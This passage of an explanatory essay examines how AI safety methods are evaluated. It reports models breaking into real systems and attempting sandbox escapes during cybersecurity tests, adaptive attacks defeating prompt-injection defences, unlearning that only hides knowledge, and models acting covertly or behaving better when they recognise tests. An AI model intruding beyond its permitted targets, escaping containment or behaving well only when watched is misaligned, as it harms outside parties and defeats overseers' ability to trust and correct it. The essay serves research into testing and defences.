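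Their suspicion is reasonable and also convenient. Nosek and Errington's advice to decide beforehand what a failure would mean applies here, because the attempt changed the model, the data and the training system at once, and a failure could be blamed on any of them.

A rough calculation suggests how much this failure should change someone's mind. Suppose a method of general value would succeed only half the time at a first attempt like this because of implementation trouble, while a method that exploits quirks of the original data would succeed 10% of the time. The failure then multiplies the odds that the method has general value by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which is a modest reduction. A second failure, after the researchers had let the model reason about each reply, would be much harder to dismiss.

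Wen and colleagues discuss the elicitation problem, but they also write that their agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in particular datasets and models, and that an idea transfers only where that structure is present again. If so, there may be no single answer to whether the ideas work on production models.

### From conversations to long tasks

A method can improve a model's behavior in one setting and not in another. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that safety training on chat-style prompts had made a model behave well in chat-style tests but left it misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a job. The model did behave better in conversation, so a claim limited to conversation would have been true.

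The gap matters more as people give models longer tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of chats and 30% of agentic tasks, and agentic tasks make up a fifth of its use (invented figures). It then misbehaves in 6.8% of all uses, nearly seven times the rate a chat benchmark would measure, and testing more chats would not correct the estimate.

The August study did little to test this kind of shift. Its Petri conversations lasted at most five turns. The prompt-injection test used tools, but most of the other hidden benchmarks did not. The methods may work in long tasks, but the short conversations are weak evidence for that.

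### What Anthropic's audits missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must obtain a secret from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

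In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although it had plenty of evidence that it was not.

Anthropic's audits before release did not indicate that the model would misbehave this severely. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. It has since built such tests, and others in which a model can finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. All of these tests are fully simulated.

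| Model | Severely harmful act in the capture-the-flag test | Attempted escape in the sandbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Both columns concern recklessness in pursuit of a task, but the rank correlation between them is exactly zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked in the better half of the models on the first test and was the worst on the second. Anthropic's own figures for attempted escapes contradict its statement that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models across the replications. Eight models are too few to show that the two behaviours are unrelated, and Anthropic cautions against reading a precise order into the results, because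 they depend on details of the automated auditor. Still, the first test alone would have given little indication of which models would try to leave a sandbox.

In a third test, based on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, none of these eight models carried out the simulated attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs, so the test could produce a bad result.

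In all three tests, a harmful act could mean that the model is reckless, or that it has correctly recognised a simulation and would behave differently elsewhere. Whenever a model in the capture-the-flag test committed a severe harm, it had correctly written that some or all of its surroundings were fake. But Mythos 5 acted on the same belief when it was wrong. The simulated tests alone cannot show which explanation is right, and it would be wrong to run the experiment on real companies.

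Anthropic could do part of this testing by replaying the original incidents with one thing changed. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. The researchers restarted the model at different points during the attack and counted how often it acted against the company's site.

| Change to the record | Model acts against the site |
|---|---|
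| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing a real, long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Explicit note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised changed the behaviour substantially, but more evidence that the company was real did not change it. Each version alters a single feature, so comparing them shows which condition the behaviour depended on. For Mythos 5, by contrast, making the simulation less believable had little effect until the evidence that it was a simulation became unmistakable.

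The assessment also describes something close to an ablation that went wrong. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included early versions of tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The training for the other left these tasks out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse in the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version more useful, and Anthropic released it.

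The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks and compared it with the released model on biased reasoning, the habit of explaining away evidence that gets in the way of finishing a job. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the new version averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1. Because the new version was trained on a wider range of tasks than the ones removed, the difference doesn't measure the exact effect of removing them. But the earlier tests included no cybersecurity exercise like the ones in which the models went wrong, so they were unlikely to show the benefit of training a model to give up.

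## Searching for failures after the result is reported

Anthropic built its unsolvable cybersecurity exercises only after real incidents had shown where its models go wrong. A tester can also look for weaknesses in advance by reading how a method works and asking where it is most likely to fail.

In adversarial follow-up, the tester reads the method first and then picks cases where the score is likely to misrepresent the safety property, whereas a held-out test is chosen without regard to the particular method. For example, a tester who saw the benchmark's phrasing repeated in recipe Y's training data would reword the requests and find that the model helps with far more of them than its score suggests. Petri's improvised conversations fall between the two, because the auditor adapts to the model's replies but doesn't need to know how the model was trained.

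Security researchers call an attack "adaptive" if someone designs it after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). If the developers repair the defence, the tester has to start again with the new version.

A search that finds a failure is more conclusive than one that finds none. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack shows that a defence can be bypassed, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. A single failure therefore refutes a general claim, such as the claim that a model never reveals a password.

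Finding a failure does not refute a claim about a rate. Someone who says that recipe X makes a model help with fewer harmful requests has already conceded that it still helps with some, and a determined tester will find them. To produce evidence against the claim, the tester should describe the kind of request that fails, draw a fresh sample of it, and try both the trained and untrained models on that sample. Recipe Y does badly in this comparison because its model helps with 38% of the reworded requests, compared with 40% for the untrained model.

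A search that finds nothing is worth only as much as its chance of finding something. Let *s* be the probability that the search would have exposed a serious weakness if there was one. If a sound method always survives the search, then

odds that the method is sound, after a failed search = odds before / (1 − *s*)

An *s* of 0.9 raises the odds tenfold, while an *s* of 0.1 barely changes them. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, describes a search with an *s* close to zero. The researchers ran a published attack program against several defended models, but for most of them the program's reward stayed at exactly zero and so could not distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to attacks written in advance.

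### Image defences that replicated and then failed

An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier gets it wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined the defences in nine papers accepted at a leading 2018 conference. Each defence was reported to resist such pictures even if the attacker knew everything about the network. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient, the slope an attacker uses to find which small change will fool the classifier. This made the usual attacks fail, but the classifiers could still be fooled. Using attacks that worked around the hidden gradients, the researchers defeated six of the defences completely and one partly.

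In two of these cases, they first reproduced the published result, so an auditor who stopped at replication would have approved both defenses. One defended classifier got 80% of altered pictures right against the original paper's attack, as reported, but only 30% against their own attack. That was worse than the 47% for a simpler training method without the new component. Another paper reported over 60% for its strongest versions. They reproduced that result too, but accuracy then fell to 0% under their attack.

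A third paper had dismissed a stronger test of its own defence as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one that accounted for the defence's randomness, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The claims in the other two papers held up. Both papers trained the network on adversarial examples, and one claimed only 16% accuracy, having already tested the network against a strong attack.

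By 2020, developers of nearly every new image defence ran their own adaptive test on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they took from top conferences, although almost all had been through such a test and the code for every one was available. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to theirs. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail, but it is good evidence that developers tend to test their own work too leniently, whether or not they mean to.

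Researchers can mistake a list of warning signs for a complete test. The 2018 paper listed five signs of a hidden gradient and cautioned that they might not cover every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers then began treating the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound.

### Twelve defences for language models

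In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that research on language models had gone backwards, with most papers testing their defences on a fixed list of old attacks or with a weak general-purpose search. The team tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human entrants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but under adaptive testing the rate was above 90% for most of them.

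Seven of the defences can be added to an existing agent. The table gives the results on prompt-injection tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The automated search had up to 800 tries at each task. The team produced the fixed-attack figures itself rather than taking them from the original papers.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
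| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The row without a defence matters as much as the others. PIGuard stopped some attacks that succeeded against the undefended agent, but the agent also completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. The jailbreak methods in the August 2026 study similarly improved safety by refusing requests. Spotlighting kept the agent useful but stopped almost no attacks.

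The remaining five defenses did no better. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, was 2%, but the search reached 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence. The adaptive search then succeeded on 75% of tasks. A new defence tested on that agent with the fixed attack would have received a perfect score even if it did nothing.

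Knowing the method helped the attacker but was not essential. Against MELON on another model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

The competition also gives a rare measurement of *s*. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one person succeeded in every one, so the search missed about nine of the 29 weaknesses. By the formula above, a failed search of that quality multiplies the odds by 3.2, which would raise 50% confidence in a defence to 76%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them tried and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

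A tester can also mistake a high attack score for a failure of the defence. One automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo the phrase but gave little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every attack by hand.

They also left out a family of defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, because the attack was bound to fail against these in most of the paper's scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, but without them the paper shows that twelve particular defences are weak, not that every possible defence is.

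### Retests in 2026

Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies a lot. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers seven defences on a model with four billion parameters. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model the rise was 11.5 points. The adaptive runs used only 40 cases, picked because they were vulnerable, which may explain part of the rise. The paper also proposes a rival defence, which creates an incentive to find fault with the others.

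Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *BrowseSafe++*, testing agents instead of published defences. They collected prompt injections, most of them from real websites, and tried them on seven web-browsing agents with 1,024 tasks each. The injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks as written, and on 30.66% to 95.41% when a program could revise them after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all.

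The original results were also a poor guide to the results after revision. The original injections fooled Kimi K2 on 0.59% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on 2.05%, so Kimi looked safer. After revision, the injections fooled Kimi on 95.41% of tasks and Sonnet on 30.66%. Some of the rise must come from allowing 64 attempts instead of one, but a real attacker can also write better injections and try repeatedly.

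At least one defence has held up so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which works outside the model, and found that a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who knows about a defence can always use the standard attack, so a good adaptive search should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. The paper used a single hand-written template, and it calls the contrast with weaker defences suggestive rather than conclusive. Progent's developers had obtained similar rates with their own adaptive attacks, which adds some support.

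Adversarial follow-up also misses some problems. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four conditions or in none, depending on which text the evaluators gave it during scoring. The attack, prompts and judge were the same in both cases. A stronger attack wouldn't have exposed this dependence, but someone reading the evaluation code might have noticed it.

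### Knowledge removed or only hidden

Removing the feature that a test measures can leave the underlying problem intact. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives an example from privacy research, where an attacker tries to work out what data a developer used. One defence cut a naive attacker's score to 0.548, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who knew about the defence and used a different statistic brought the score back up to 0.694.

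The same doubt applies to unlearning, which means training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Researchers usually measure it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for example, treats lower accuracy on WMDP as a sign of stronger forgetting. But a model could also score badly because training has hidden the knowledge without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes unlearning methods that do this, and uses further training to distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. Hidden knowledge should come back much faster than the model could learn it from scratch.

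Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover its biology knowledge, first with prompts alone and then by tampering with its weights or internal activations. Four of the methods show the range of results. Random guessing would score 25%.

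| Accuracy on hazardous biology questions | After unlearning | Best attack by prompt | Best attack by tampering | Share of the drop reversed by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

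Before the tampering, the four models had nearly the same accuracy, from 24% to 28%. Across all eight methods, the best tampering attack brought accuracy back to between 36% and 71%. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of further training were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning. The one method that resisted tampering had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently, so the model's low score is weak evidence that the method removed the knowledge cleanly.

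One objection is that the extra training may have taught the model the answers again. The training texts for the strongest attacks were biology papers, including some from the set the model was supposed to forget. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) recommends comparing the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forbidden material. If harmless extra training brings out the answers in the unlearned model but not in the other, the unlearned model must have kept some of the forbidden knowledge. But training a large model twice is usually too expensive.

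An easier control is to vary how relevant the extra text is. *BLUR* (2025) compares closely related text, loosely related text and meaningless filler. Related text revived the most knowledge, which fits both relearning and hidden knowledge. But filler also revived some, and a model can't learn biology from filler, so that part of the recovery suggests the knowledge was hidden.

Results like these have shaped how researchers describe the field. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) surveys earlier work and concludes that later training undoes the removal of knowledge by editing a model's weights, and that even the methods designed to resist tampering leave the knowledge in the parameters.

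Whether this matters depends on who can change the model. If a company keeps the weights private and customers can only send prompts, hiding the knowledge may be good enough. Against Representation Rerouting, the best prompt gained only two points. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can do the extra training. Che and colleagues also found that tampering results helped predict how a model would fare against prompt attacks its developers hadn't seen, so the test is worth running in either case.

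### What 300 clean trials show

Testers often report that they tried something many times and nothing went wrong. If they drew their trials at random, this puts a limit on the failure rate. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. A single failure would raise it to 1.6%. At a rate of 0.99%, a company that handles a million requests a day would still have almost 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

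The trials also have to be independent. If the tester wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, for which the bound is 9.5%. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound, from 1% to 2%.

The bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the 300. Suppose a model fails on one odd kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 of what users send. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. An opponent who discovers it will send nothing else, so the model's failure rate will be 0.001% for ordinary users and 100% for the opponent.

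*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts by an automated attacker to extract secrets from nine defended systems. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

The formula would give a bound of 0.02%, but that bound doesn't apply because the attacker wrote its new attempts in response to earlier ones, so they were not random draws. The result is still better evidence of security than 15,000 random requests would be. The same attacker had beaten the other kinds of defence, so its *s* was probably well above zero.

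### Stating the threat model and the budget

We would learn very little from finding a failure in an unlimited search, because recipes X and Y would both eventually fail. If a model resists each attempt 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 47% chance in 64. In 800 attempts, the attacker is almost certain to succeed.

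Researchers should say in advance which search for failures their method is supposed to survive. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and whether the attacker can try things out on the system. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence under the threat model its authors had chosen, so nobody could object that the test had been changed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several published defences under harder conditions than the original papers had, so it presents its results as the outcome of that harder test, not as a correction of those papers.

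Researchers disagree more about how large a budget to allow the attacker. Athalye and colleagues think it meaningless to cap the attacker's computing power artificially, for example at fewer than several thousand steps, and Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), however, argues for evaluations that take the attacker's computing effort into account. These positions are compatible if the budget matches what a real attacker could use. A chatbot company that blocks accounts after a few suspicious messages can reasonably focus on the first ten attempts. Someone who plants instructions on a web page can practise on a private copy of the agent for weeks, so a limit of ten attempts would be unrealistic.

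A tester can report the success rate at several budgets instead of one, alongside the untreated system's rates at the same budgets. For recipe X, the attacker might be someone who has read the recipe, can send prompts but can't alter the weights, and gets 100 attempts per request. A usable claim might be that this attacker will succeed on at most 30% of a fresh sample of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the model without the recipe. These figures are invented, but a second team could test such a claim and find it false.

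## Checking that the component works through the safety property

Attack success rates measure how well a trained model resists attacks, but not what the training changed in the model. An ablation tests only whether removing the component changes the score. A mechanism check tests whether the component changes the safety property, and whether that change affects the score.

Some disposition, such as a general unwillingness to help with harmful requests, has to cause both a model's benchmark score before release and its behaviour after release, because the later behaviour can't cause the earlier score. A component works through the safety property if it changes that disposition and the score changes as a result.

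### Splitting an effect by its route

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to divide a treatment's effect between the routes it could take. Let S(*c*, *p*) be the score of a model trained with the component (*c* = 1) or without it (*c* = 0) when its safety property is at level *p*. Let P₁ and P₀ be the levels of the property with and without the component. Then

total effect = S(1, P₁) − S(0, P₀)

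effect through the property = S(1, P₁) − S(1, P₀)

effect that bypasses the property = S(1, P₀) − S(0, P₀)

The effects through and around the property add up to the total.

In the invented example, the key components of recipes X and Y each lower harmful compliance on the benchmark by 27 points. Compliance with real requests falls by 25 points for X and by 1 for Y. If each point of real compliance is worth one point on the benchmark, the effects divide like this:

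| Harmful compliance on the benchmark | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without the component, S(0, P₀) | 37% | 37% |
| With the component, S(1, P₁) | 10% | 10% |
| With the component, but real behaviour unimproved, S(1, P₀) | 35% | 11% |
| Fall through the property | 25 points | 1 point |
| Fall that bypasses the property | 2 points | 26 points |

Nobody can measure S(1, P₀) directly, because it describes a model that went through the training but kept the disposition it would have had without that training. The 35% and 11% depend on the one-for-one assumption.

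An auditor without the figures for real requests knows only that the two routes add up to 27 points. All or none of the 27 could come through the property. The component could even make real behaviour worse, raising the score by 3 points, while lowering it by 30 through a loophole.

Measuring the property with a second proxy helps, but that proxy's faults will affect the result. If it picks up only half of the improvement in X's real behaviour, 12.5 points of X's gain will seem to come from the property and 14.5 from a loophole. Even if the researcher randomly chooses which runs get the component, a factor that affects both the property and the score can also distort this split, as it can with surrogate endpoints in medicine.

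### Predictions, negative controls and doses

A researcher who can't measure the split can work out what results each route would produce and test for them. The predictions should come before the test, since it is easy to think of a mechanism that fits a known result. In the August 2026 study, the write-ups that Chen and colleagues required before training covered the motivation, the training objective, the data and the settings, but not where the method should make no difference, which the agents could have added in a sentence with little effort.

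A negative control is a test on which the claimed mechanism should have no effect. Suppose a researcher writes harmless requests in the benchmark's phrasing, and the model refuses 3% of them without either component, 4% with X's component and 70% with Y's. A component that works by making the model recognise harm should not change the answers to harmless questions, so the increase with Y's component needs another explanation.

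The refusal checks in the August study served as negative controls, though the study didn't use that term. Whatever made the highest-scoring rejected models look safer had also changed how they treated benign requests.

One of the agents' methods for reducing deception builds such a control into its training data. It trained the model to correct a false fact inserted into a prompt and to accept the true fact inserted into an otherwise identical prompt. According to the write-up, this forces the model to respond to whether the fact is true instead of objecting to any added text. Testing the model on new templates with true facts would check this, because a model that had only learned to object would "correct" those facts too.

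The control needs enough cases to detect a change that matters. If refusals of harmless prompts rise from 3% to 5% on separate samples of 200, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about −2 to 6 percentage points. A researcher who reports "no significant effect" could be overlooking a doubling of needless refusals. Even with enough cases, finding no change in the control rules out only the loopholes that would have affected it.

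Researchers can also vary the dose, for example by training with none, half or all of the component's data. These figures are invented:

| Harmful compliance | No dose | Half dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe X, benchmark | 37% | 24% | 10% |
| Recipe X, reworded requests | 37% | 25% | 12% |
| Recipe Y, benchmark | 37% | 23% | 10% |
| Recipe Y, reworded requests | 39% | 39% | 38% |

The researcher should compare the benchmark with a separate measure of the property. If the mechanism is genuine, the two should move together at every dose. A smooth curve on the benchmark is no evidence of a genuine mechanism, since Y has one as well. As in an ablation, the researcher should replace the missing data with neutral text.

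The most direct check is to block a suspected rival route and see how much of the effect remains. Rewording the prompts blocks such a route for recipe Y, and nearly all of the effect disappears. Rewording is easy because a researcher controls the prompt, but blocking a route that runs through something the model infers is much harder.

### Recognition of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is an obvious alternative to a real safety improvement as the explanation for a lower misconduct score, because a training method could make the model better at spotting tests without changing how it behaves when it doesn't detect one.

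Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 2% when it does (invented figures). Before training it recognises a fifth of the tests, and afterwards four-fifths. With *a* as the share of tests it recognises,

measured rate = 2% × *a* + 20% × (1 − *a*)

The measured rate of misbehavior falls by about two-thirds, from 16.4% to 5.6%. But if the model recognizes real use, it will still misbehave in 20% of cases there.

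Training can plausibly have this effect. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model a chance to do something badly wrong, and some of the model's safety tests took the same form. Anthropic left such prompts out when training Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary training may also have this effect. According to bharadwaj's summary, work by the research company Goodfire and Britain's AI Security Institute found that newer open models more often mention being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. One comparison was between two versions of the OLMo model that had the same training data and differed only in some additional training.

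### The anti-scheming study

The best-known attempt to address this rival explanation is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information, on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

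The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested, so Schoen and colleagues intervened on that reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the intervention as injecting or removing evaluation-aware passages. The models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested and more often when they were not. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that recognizing the tests caused part of the drop in covert actions.

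The untrained o3 acted covertly in 13 of every 100 runs, and training reduced this by 12.6 percentage points. Assuming that o3 never acted covertly once it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it previously acted covertly for recognition alone to explain the reduction. The figure for o4-mini is also about 97%. If o3 had newly recognised only half of those tests, recognition would explain 6.5 points of the reduction, and something else would have to explain the other 6.1.

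Recognition could therefore explain the whole drop only if the models recognised the test in nearly all the runs that mattered. I doubt that they did, but we can't tell from their written reasoning, since a model may recognise a test without writing so. The calculation also assumes that recognition has the same effect before and after training. Training might have made the model more careful when it believes someone is watching, which would also lower the score but wouldn't help in real use.

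Editing a model's reasoning is also awkward because the model then has to continue from text it didn't write. Results differ between models too. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. Jonnalagadda (2026) treats prompt framing as a separate question and asks whether its effects on behaviour pass through measured awareness at all. A sentence in the system prompt is present from the start, while an edit partway through the model's reasoning may come after its answer is already settled.

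### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Anthropic has tried to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by changing its internal activations, which might also catch awareness that the model doesn't write down. The researchers first need a direction in the activations that represents being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the report released with the model, gives an example of two matching prompts. One describes the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other describes it as having a conversation with a user. The direction is the difference between the activations on the two prompts. Pushing the activations the opposite way during a test should make the model act less as though someone were testing it.

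According to a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour in that model, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt, but had limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern. Suppression raised cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and the altered model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, suppression reportedly increased deception more sharply than in earlier models.

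These results suggest that good misuse scores depend partly on the model recognizing that it is being tested. But Anthropic offers another reading of the Opus 4.6 result, in which wondering whether a request is a test is part of how the model spots misuse. If so, the model would also wonder this about a real criminal's request and refuse it. In mediation terms, recognition would then lie on the path through the safety property, and suppressing it would remove some of the genuine effect.

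thezvi remarks that this doesn't sound very hard to test. Researchers could take real misuse attempts from past conversations, check whether the model internally treats them as tests, and see whether suppression makes it comply with them. If the model treats tests this way but not real attempts, Anthropic's more comfortable reading is wrong.

Donnelly and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on WildChat, a collection of conversations with real users. A language model read Qwen's reasoning and found suspicion that the user was probing it in 9.5% of cases, and comments that the prompt looked like a test question in 7.5%. So models do sometimes mistake real use for a test, though WildChat users were anonymous and some were probably testing the model.

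Small effects from suppression are hard to interpret when the suppression may not have worked. According to thezvi, Anthropic's intervention reduced Opus 4.6's expressed awareness but had little effect on its unexpressed awareness. In the Mythos Preview results, measured awareness and misbehaviour tended to rise together across six versions of the intervention, the opposite of what we would expect if the model behaved well because it recognised tests. Six points can't support much of a theory, but they raise the question of whether the measure of awareness was tracking what the intervention changed.

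### A rule against methods that raise awareness

In three parts of the August study, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. They applied the rule in the week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and in the experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, where Petri supplied the score. A language model rated each audit conversation for evaluation awareness on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rating had to be no worse than the untrained model's. They did not apply the rule in the ten main searches on small models.

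The awareness rule seems to have excluded few methods. In the 32-billion-parameter run, 63 of the 73 rejections were for over-refusal alone, so at most ten involved the awareness rule. Either the methods seldom raised awareness, or the judge often missed it when they did.

The judge rated conversations, so it could miss awareness that a model did not mention. Donnelly and colleagues report tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. Judging by spontaneous mentions alone would have wrongly suggested that Opus 4.5 was the more aware of the two.

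Selection could make this worse. An agent that submits hundreds of models under the rule keeps those in which the judge detects little awareness, and some of these may still be aware but no longer mention it. This could happen without any of the August agents intending it, just as a leaderboard favours submissions that exploit loopholes.

The rule also treats awareness as a single quantity. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a study of the open model Qwen3-32B, distinguishes reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning about whether the user is testing the model's boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities. A method that raised one kind of awareness and lowered the other could satisfy the rule and still change the safety score substantially.

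I would still keep the rule, because it takes almost no extra work once the audits exist and it catches the crudest cases. It would be stronger if the researchers also asked each model after the conversation to estimate how likely it was that the conversation was a test, and compared its answers with the untrained model's.

### When internal labels are wrong

All this internal evidence depends on researchers having labelled the right thing. To test that, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to keep printing the sign but stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The sign gives researchers a label for each conversation, which they don't have for an ordinary model.

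The model used the sign much as intended. It printed the sign for 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding to the system prompt that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, and adding that it was not lowered the rate to zero. Varying the suspected cause in steps therefore changed how often the sign appeared.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using three kinds of tool built on the original model. They scored each tool by the chance that it would rank a conversation with the sign above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

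| Tool | How it reads the model | Best median score on four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Position along a chosen direction | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | Words that an activation makes more likely later | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracles | A second model answers questions about an activation | 0.632 |

Even these scores overstate how well the tools work, because each comes from the best of many versions (ten probes and 22 lens readouts, for example). None of the tools predicted the sign reliably.

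One probe scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems but between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three datasets. It had probably picked up something about the opening word of the reasoning prompts. Every prompt in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973. A researcher who had tested the probe only on the reasoning problems could have mistaken it for a working detector of evaluation awareness.

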